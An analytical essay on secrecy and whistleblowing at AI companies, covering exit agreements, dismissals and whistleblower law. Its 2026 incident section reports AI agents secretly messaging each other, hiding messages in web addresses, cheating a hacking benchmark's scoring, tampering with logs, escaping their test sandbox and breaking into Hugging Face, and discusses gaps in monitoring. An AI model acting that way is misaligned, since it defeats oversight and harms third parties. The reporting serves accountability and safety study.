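3. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to get advice, OpenAI pressed them to sign and warned one that refusing "could impact your equity".
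4. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity. It told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

OpenAI could make the last threat, to block share sales, and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But shares are of little use to someone who can never sell them. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

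Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract. He estimated that the equity he gave up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. A confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say, but he could tell people about the exit contract and say that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence.

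The ban on mentioning the agreement probably did more to keep the policy in place than the ban on criticism. People joining OpenAI could not ask former employees about the exit terms, and current staff had no reason to protest terms they had never seen. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay posted online soon afterwards, said that the company had kept many current employees from realizing what was happening. Piper's first article caused an uproar inside the company.

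### What the executives knew, and when they changed the terms

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the contracts on 17 May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy. A spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality," when she asked whether it was.

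The next day Altman apologized. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and said the company was already changing the paperwork. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made these statements hard to believe. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that held the equity. They contained the same rule and let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. His signature proves that he was given the terms thirteen months before he apologized for them, but he may not have known what they were, since chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them.

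In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit terms, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The judge refused to accept the brief containing his declaration, so nobody tested his claim in court.

On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

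These dates are unusually good evidence that secrecy delayed a correction. The provision had existed for about five years. According to Kwon, people with the power to change it knew of the problem by April 2024. Five days after the first article appeared, OpenAI promised to release former staff.

Altman's claim that OpenAI was already fixing its exit paperwork could well be true, and Kokotajlo's refusal that April may have brought the clause to the lawyers' attention. But new paperwork would have helped only people who had not yet left. Altman's first apology invited worried former employees to contact him individually, and the general release came only as Vox was publishing the documents. The publicity almost certainly caused the general release.

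It is much less certain what else the contracts hid. Nobody has identified a specific safety problem at OpenAI that would have come out sooner without them. Some former employees may have held back serious warnings, while others had nothing critical to say or had never noticed the clause. Even after the release, few people publicly confirmed that they were free to speak, so outsiders still could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because a contract bound them.

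### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In mid-2024, a LessWrong user wrote that the company had asked employees to promise not to disparage it and to keep the promise secret.

McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded in early July that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing pay they had already earned. Anthropic had included them in some severance agreements, he said, but now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since the beginning of June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

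McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied below the statement that his agreement had been "very explicit" in forbidding him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it. The company then clarified that people could disclose their agreements even if a non-disclosure clause had previously forbidden it.

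Someone leaving Anthropic could turn down a severance payment and keep everything she had earned, while someone leaving OpenAI stood to lose several years' pay. But at both companies, secret promises not to criticize the company made it similarly hard to find out what former employees thought of it.

Anthropic's timing suggests that seeing another company embarrassed can lead a company to correct the same mistake. Anthropic began to remove the terms about ten days after OpenAI gave in, and before anyone had publicly accused Anthropic of using them. Under Bostrom's template hazard, news of bad conduct encourages imitation. Here the news did the opposite, probably because OpenAI had been publicly criticized for its conduct. The forum post came later and seems only to have prompted Anthropic to admit that the agreements existed and to let people talk about them.

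### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He and the company agree that OpenAI accused him of leaking confidential information, but they disagree about most other details of the dismissal.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, colleagues found the memo useful, and after a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, who then pressed the company's leaders about security. He said the leaders were unhappy and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

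The alleged leak involved a different document, of ideas about the safety measures OpenAI would need in future. Aschenbrenner said he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that it had dismissed him, rather than just warning him, because of the earlier memo.

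OpenAI denied that he lost his job for raising security concerns. It also disputed his description of its security, and told The New York Times that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined the company. He and OpenAI may have been referring to different incidents.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be unpopular for bypassing his managers. The written warning would settle the most important question, but neither side has published it. If it was for sending a security memo to directors, then OpenAI was restricting what its own board could hear, and for no good reason, since directors already owe the company confidentiality. If it was for something else, his account is much weaker.

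Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets from foreign governments more closely, and says he got into trouble for telling this to people inside the company who could make it do so. His case therefore doesn't fit neatly into an argument between secrecy and openness. OpenAI did strengthen its security over the following year, but it had other reasons to, including the accusations against DeepSeek, so the memo's influence is hard to judge. The company has since dismissed three more safety researchers in a dispute with some of the same features (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

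### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, two weeks after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

The letter asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against such criticism by taking away someone's vested pay. It asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. It also asked companies to support open criticism by their staff, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Finally, it asked companies not to punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

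OpenAI had an anonymous hotline, but the signatories wanted a channel that reached outside the company. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

The letter said very little about what the signatories wanted to warn people about. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from saying more. They might also have seemed thin because the signatories worried mainly about the future. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, which was roughly the problem the letter complained about.

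Microsoft confirmed the one specific charge after The New York Times published Kokotajlo's account, changing its earlier answer to say that it had run the tests in India before the joint safety committee reviewed them. By then, about eighteen months had passed since the tests. The independent directors had known for much of that time, but the public had not, and apparently neither had a company spokesman.

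The disclosure came too late to correct anything, because the committee had approved the tests long before the public heard of them. But outsiders could now see that the directors' worry about India concerned a real lapse, which nobody could have learned from WilmerHale's published findings.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting violations. They also said the non-disparagement terms contained no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

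OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. But a policy and a contract can contradict each other, and an employee deciding whether to call a regulator may worry more about the contract she signed. If she has no lawyer, she may obey a clause that no court would uphold.

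OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms six weeks before the complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused that change. Whether it had any other effect depends on how the agreements' terms about regulators before July 2024 compare with the later ones, which anyone with both versions could easily check.

### Limits on publishing research about risk

Some restrictions affected people who did not want to leave or accuse anyone. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own, but "the constraints have become too much" for him.

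OpenAI dissolved his team at about the same time. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she looked for similar work elsewhere in the company and found none. She told the court that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission if nobody did such work.

OpenAI's economists later made a similar complaint. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the economic research team had left. People familiar with the matter said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputed that it was holding research back, and Kwon argued that a company in its position should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

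Publication review is the weakest evidence in this group of cases because there are no dates to compare. Brundage did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked, or a mistake that the paper would have exposed. Review can also improve research if the reviewers are looking for errors. But a researcher who expects a long argument with the communications department may never start an awkward project, leaving no rejected draft to find.

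## The 2026 agent break-ins and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers. OpenAI has since published a good deal about what its staff noticed and when, so this case has a documented timeline, which most disputes about secrecy lack.

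### What staff noticed before the break-in

The agents were supposed to work separately. In May they began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and so turned it into an unplanned message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report of 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
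|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board during ExploitGym. They advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and made repairs. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board. |
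| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without naming a culprit. |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. They connected them with the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

One team saw the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and the on-call staff saw it two weeks before. In a post quoted by WIRED, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that in early July "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms". The July repairs happened to wipe the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

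Anyone who had combined the three observations would have known that agents in separate tests were cooperating and that some had been getting onto the internet for weeks. This is much more alarming than a broken package store. Stuckey said his staff's working theory at the time was "wildly different" from what they know now.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the signals "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

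WIRED asked why the people who knew about the message board had not told Stuckey or other executives, and a spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight. Compartmentalization may be part of the answer, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI kept internal, and the company limits who may discuss some of its projects. But Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains the same facts without any rule against talking. The team in May saw an agent behaving oddly, the staff on call in June were handling a network alert, and the responders in July were fixing an outage. Each group could finish its own job without learning what the others had seen.

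The 27 June decision looks more like an ordinary misjudgement. The people on call knew about the message board and let the test continue. The test was designed to make agents hack things, so some suspicious network activity may have seemed normal to them.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

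In August OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from new models, and spread its work across other groups. There is a reasonable case for this, since a risk specialist who works alongside the people running a test may see things that would never appear in a report to a separate team. But someone on a central team might have compared the May observation with the June one. OpenAI seems to accept the argument for a central team in emergencies, since its technical report includes a plan to centralize incident response.

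Hugging Face's openness may have helped a little. The company announced the break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything, so OpenAI's investigators could compare a public event with their own logs. But the investigators had also contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and would probably have learned of the break-in from that conversation.

### Warnings that reached executives

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the article and calls for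 OpenAI's management to be replaced.

The warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they seem to have put the release schedule first. Internal secrecy therefore does not explain this failure.

The two employees also appear to have been right. Before July, OpenAI's monitors read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but they did not cover the tests in which the break-in began. OpenAI said in August that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In October it replayed the events and put the figure at more than 30 hours, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

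It is still easy to judge the executives too harshly, because a fair assessment, as with the *Challenger* engineers, would need the full emails and the other warnings they received that spring. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports the reply of an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman and Stuckey made most everyday security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. Altman may therefore not have known about the exchange.

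Outsiders might have learned of the two employees' warnings sooner. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and the company replied on 31 August. He and 19 colleagues later complained that the reply left out the warnings. Congress and the public heard about them four weeks after the reply, from employees who had no permission to talk to the press.

### What the outside investigators could check

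Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the main findings, about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned activity. They found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs.

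But the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. The May sighting, the June decision and the July repairs all came earlier. The investigators could check what the agents did during the break-in, but OpenAI remains nearly the only source for what its staff knew beforehand. To its credit, the company volunteered dates that make it look bad. Few outsiders could have known about the team that saw the message board in May.

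OpenAI's list of dates may also be incomplete. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal described evidence of earlier activity (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If they are right, another group inside the company knew before the July repairs that agents were communicating in secret.

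In its August blog post, OpenAI describes agents leaving notes for each other in outside systems. It gives a "hypothetical example", which it calls highly representative, of agents hiding messages in web addresses, but it doesn't name a real site. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

In his letter, he asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might be using other websites, why it had not disclosed this, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, heard of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations. He wanted answers by 24 September.

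In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects. A week later it said it would take its finished review to the committee and its Safety Advisory Group. The committee therefore knew about the break-in at roughly the same time as the public. Neither statement gives the date of the first briefing or mentions whether anyone had told the committee about the May and June observations. The committee very probably had not heard of them before the break-in, since even the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board in early July.

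Some of the missing records may come out through Congress or the states. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to his hearing on 30 September (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general also sent a subpoena (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

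Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has also sued OpenAI in California, asking for an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If it goes ahead, the group's lawyers could ask for internal messages from May and June, much as Musk's lawyers obtained evidence about the old board.

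### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. Anthropic had reported four incidents by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

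The first of these disclosures came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. According to WIRED, OpenAI's announcement set off a wider reckoning in the industry, with similar episodes coming to light at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. In 2024, Anthropic likewise began removing its non-disparagement terms soon after the scandal over OpenAI's. In both cases, one company's bad news seems to have led another to examine its own conduct.

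Ranking the two companies by how quickly they told the public would be a mistake. That comparison needs the date when someone inside first noticed each problem, and OpenAI looks slow partly because it published such dates. The error counts in Edmondson's hospital units raised the same difficulty. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to both companies in August and called for hearings. Testimony about when staff first knew of each problem would make the comparison possible.

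### Three dismissals

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Two days earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had described a secret design technique that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the search. In September, OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging Greenblatt, reportedly using disappearing messages, and suspected that they had given him details of model designs. News of the three dismissals broke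 on 1 October.

All three worked on safety. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang was a programme manager.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever doing so.

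Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished doing so.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied being The Information's source. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and let its safety researchers keep talking to researchers outside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

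OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and told NPR that each researcher had broken policies more than once. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. According to Huo, the leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In November, OpenAI announced a programme for outside assessors, so the researchers' worst fear has not come true.

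OpenAI has not explained what the three shared, who received it or which rule they broke. Its statements also leave some doubt about METR's role. It did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Fortune, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, in Huo's paraphrase. This suggests that the work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

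Greenblatt's two roles make the dispute harder to judge. In August he was one of METR's investigators, and Korbak's job was to answer the investigators' questions. In September he was an outside expert with a professional interest in whether people could still monitor Astra. The same Signal conversation could contain both legitimate help with the investigation and a leak about the new model. Distinguishing the two would require the content and dates of the messages, which are lost when messages disappear.

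People also use disappearing messages for different reasons, so their use proves little about what someone wrote. Bankman-Fried encouraged them at a company that was hiding a fraud, while Sutskever used something similar to warn OpenAI's directors about Altman.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Astra's design was also the kind of technical information that a safety-minded company has the best reasons to protect. If the three did pass the details to an outsider, many companies would have dismissed them, however good their motives.

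However, part of the news about Astra was already public. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI disclosed at the launch that the model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal cites a public post by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI. Outsiders could therefore learn that people could see less of Astra's reasoning, the most useful fact for anyone worried about safety, without knowing how the design worked.

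The three call the stated reasons a pretext. This is difficult to test from outside, because an employer looking for a pretext will usually pick a rule that the employee really did break. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats others who break the same rule. Wang's account becomes much more convincing if many recruiters still have old access to executives' inboxes and keep their jobs, whereas her case would be ordinary if OpenAI regularly dismisses people for this.

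On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The three insist they never shared anything confidential with outsiders, which complicates the separate question of whether whistleblower law protected them.

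### People who dissented openly

The dismissals followed a summer in which many people at AI companies publicly criticized the industry. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand of them signed an open letter calling for "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. According to the three researchers' letter, Wang coined the term.

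A thousand staff supported the letter's demand to slow down, so it is hard to believe that staff were generally afraid to speak. The letter also counts against the idea that people at mission-driven companies find it hardest to question the main strategy, because slowing down would change the strategy of every company involved.

Signing the letter was a fairly safe way to dissent, however, because a company cannot easily punish a thousand people and none of them had to reveal anything about a project. Some executives also came to support a slowdown, and OpenAI promised in August to pace its models' capabilities "when needed". An employee who signed might still have hesitated to tell METR that a particular monitoring tool did not work.

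Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was riskier, since he acted alone and gave up his job. Huo reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to Coxon's decision. By then, both the break-in and the race between companies that he warned about had been public for weeks. He seems to have argued mainly from publicly available facts, and did not need to expose a hidden incident.

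His warning still alarmed members of Congress, who could have read OpenAI's report themselves. They probably paid attention because someone who knew the work well, and had a good job doing it, thought the danger was serious enough to quit over. They learned what an insider believed, even if they could already have known the facts behind his belief.

Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement will also find it easiest to argue from public facts, so Coxon's reliance on them is little evidence of whether Anthropic was hiding something. It does mean that a company can protect its technical secrets without preventing people from making the broad argument against what it is doing.

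### What would reveal a chilling effect

All of this open dissent happened before October, so it can't show whether the dismissals silenced anyone. The main evidence of a chilling effect so far is the three researchers' statement that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers know those colleagues well, but they also have an interest in persuading people that OpenAI treated them badly. Colleagues who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it in public.

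The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if they were fair. OpenAI may have excellent evidence that all three leaked secrets, but their colleagues have not seen it. They have heard that the company asked people to unlock their phones, and that a man whose job was to talk to METR says he was dismissed for how he did it. A researcher deciding whether to answer an assessor's question could reasonably choose to say less than the rules allow. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI did this when they were unsure what Soares wanted kept private.

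If the stated offence is vague, people will avoid a wider range of ordinary behaviour to be safe. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without publishing anything private about the three, by telling its staff exactly which kinds of information they may give to assessors, through which apps, and with whose approval.

OpenAI could measure the effect by counting how many safety concerns its staff raised each month, and how often they contacted outside researchers, before and after the dismissals. A sharp fall in both would suggest that staff were afraid. But OpenAI had also paused some of its training and testing, so staff may have had fewer concerns to raise, and a rise could mean either that there were more problems or that staff were more willing to report them. It would help to compare the trend with the one at another AI company where nobody had lost a job in such a dispute. Anonymous interviews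 by an outside body would also help, particularly if the interviewers asked about specific occasions when someone had decided not to write to an assessor.

Different records would settle why the warnings in May and June did not get through. The most useful would be any notes written by the team that first saw the message board, and a list of who received those notes. If the team told nobody, OpenAI needs to know whether the team members thought the matter trivial, did not know whom to tell, or believed they were not allowed to discuss the project. Internal secrecy would be the cause only in the last case. The on-call notes from 27 June and the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee would fill in most of the rest.

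An independent reviewer of the dismissals would need the security team's findings, the rules in force in September and the records of earlier violations by other staff. The reviewer could also ask Greenblatt what he received. Wang's request to the IT department should be the easiest to check, because it will have a date if she filed it.

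## What law and company policy let staff disclose

Congress wrote much of American whistleblower law after financial scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Both protect people who report fraud. An employee who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous AI model may have much less protection, because releasing it may be legal.

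### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who takes information to a public body only if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the law. Suppose she finds that her company's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to get around their restrictions. If no law sets a standard for monitoring, she has nothing illegal to report, and the company may be able to dismiss her for warning the state. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticized this gap.

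Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law already contains a better test. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But the act covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger laws, but anyone can check this point in the statutes.

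### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly closes the gap. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

An employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,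 or escaping control.

The employee may also report that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, which is probably more useful. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So a company that breaks a safety promise in its framework breaks the law, and the employee doesn't need to show that 50 people might die. However, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so openly dropping a promise is usually legal.

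SB 53's special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A safety researcher clearly qualifies for the protections, but a recruiter who overhears something alarming does not. The recruiter can still use the general law to report a violation of SB 53, but not a danger that is legal. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

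The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

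This would have helped OpenAI's old board. Its independent directors learned of a skipped safety review because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor. If an employee had reported the skipped review through such a channel, the directors should have heard about it within about three months, whether or not Altman mentioned it.

An employee who sues must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A court can temporarily halt the retaliation, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

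Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rules on proof are designed for disputes like this. But she could use them only if her objections concerned a breach of the law or a danger on the scale of 50 deaths, and concerns about a chatbot's safety for children might not qualify.

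In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the law's protection for internal reports and its requirement to tell employees their rights, but wanted the law to go further.

### New York, Europe and the bill in Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower protections, so employees rely on the state's general labour law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of illegal acts, and New York is the exception because its law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, a New York employee doesn't have to work on safety or expect 50 deaths. She may tell a supervisor or a public body, but she normally has to try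 to tell her employer before going to a public body.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Requiring a breach restricts staff less here than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be illegal.

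The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than California's SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members. If an employer penalizes someone who has made a report, the employer has to prove that it did so for another reason. In some circumstances the Directive also protects people who go to the press. But it takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, so it probably protects an employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

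The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to private employees. It would protect any company's current and former employees and contractors when they report a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. They could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company who can deal with the problem.

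The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security is an example.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for her costs. No contract could remove these rights or force her into arbitration. But the bill protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, so it would not have freed Sarah Wynn-Williams to promote her book about Facebook.

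Grassley had written to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements in August 2024, after obtaining a copy of a letter from the whistleblowers who had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Grassley (2024)). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives such agreements as a reason for the bill. Whether or not the complaint changed OpenAI's contracts, it may therefore have helped to produce the bill. *Support Grows* also reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it.

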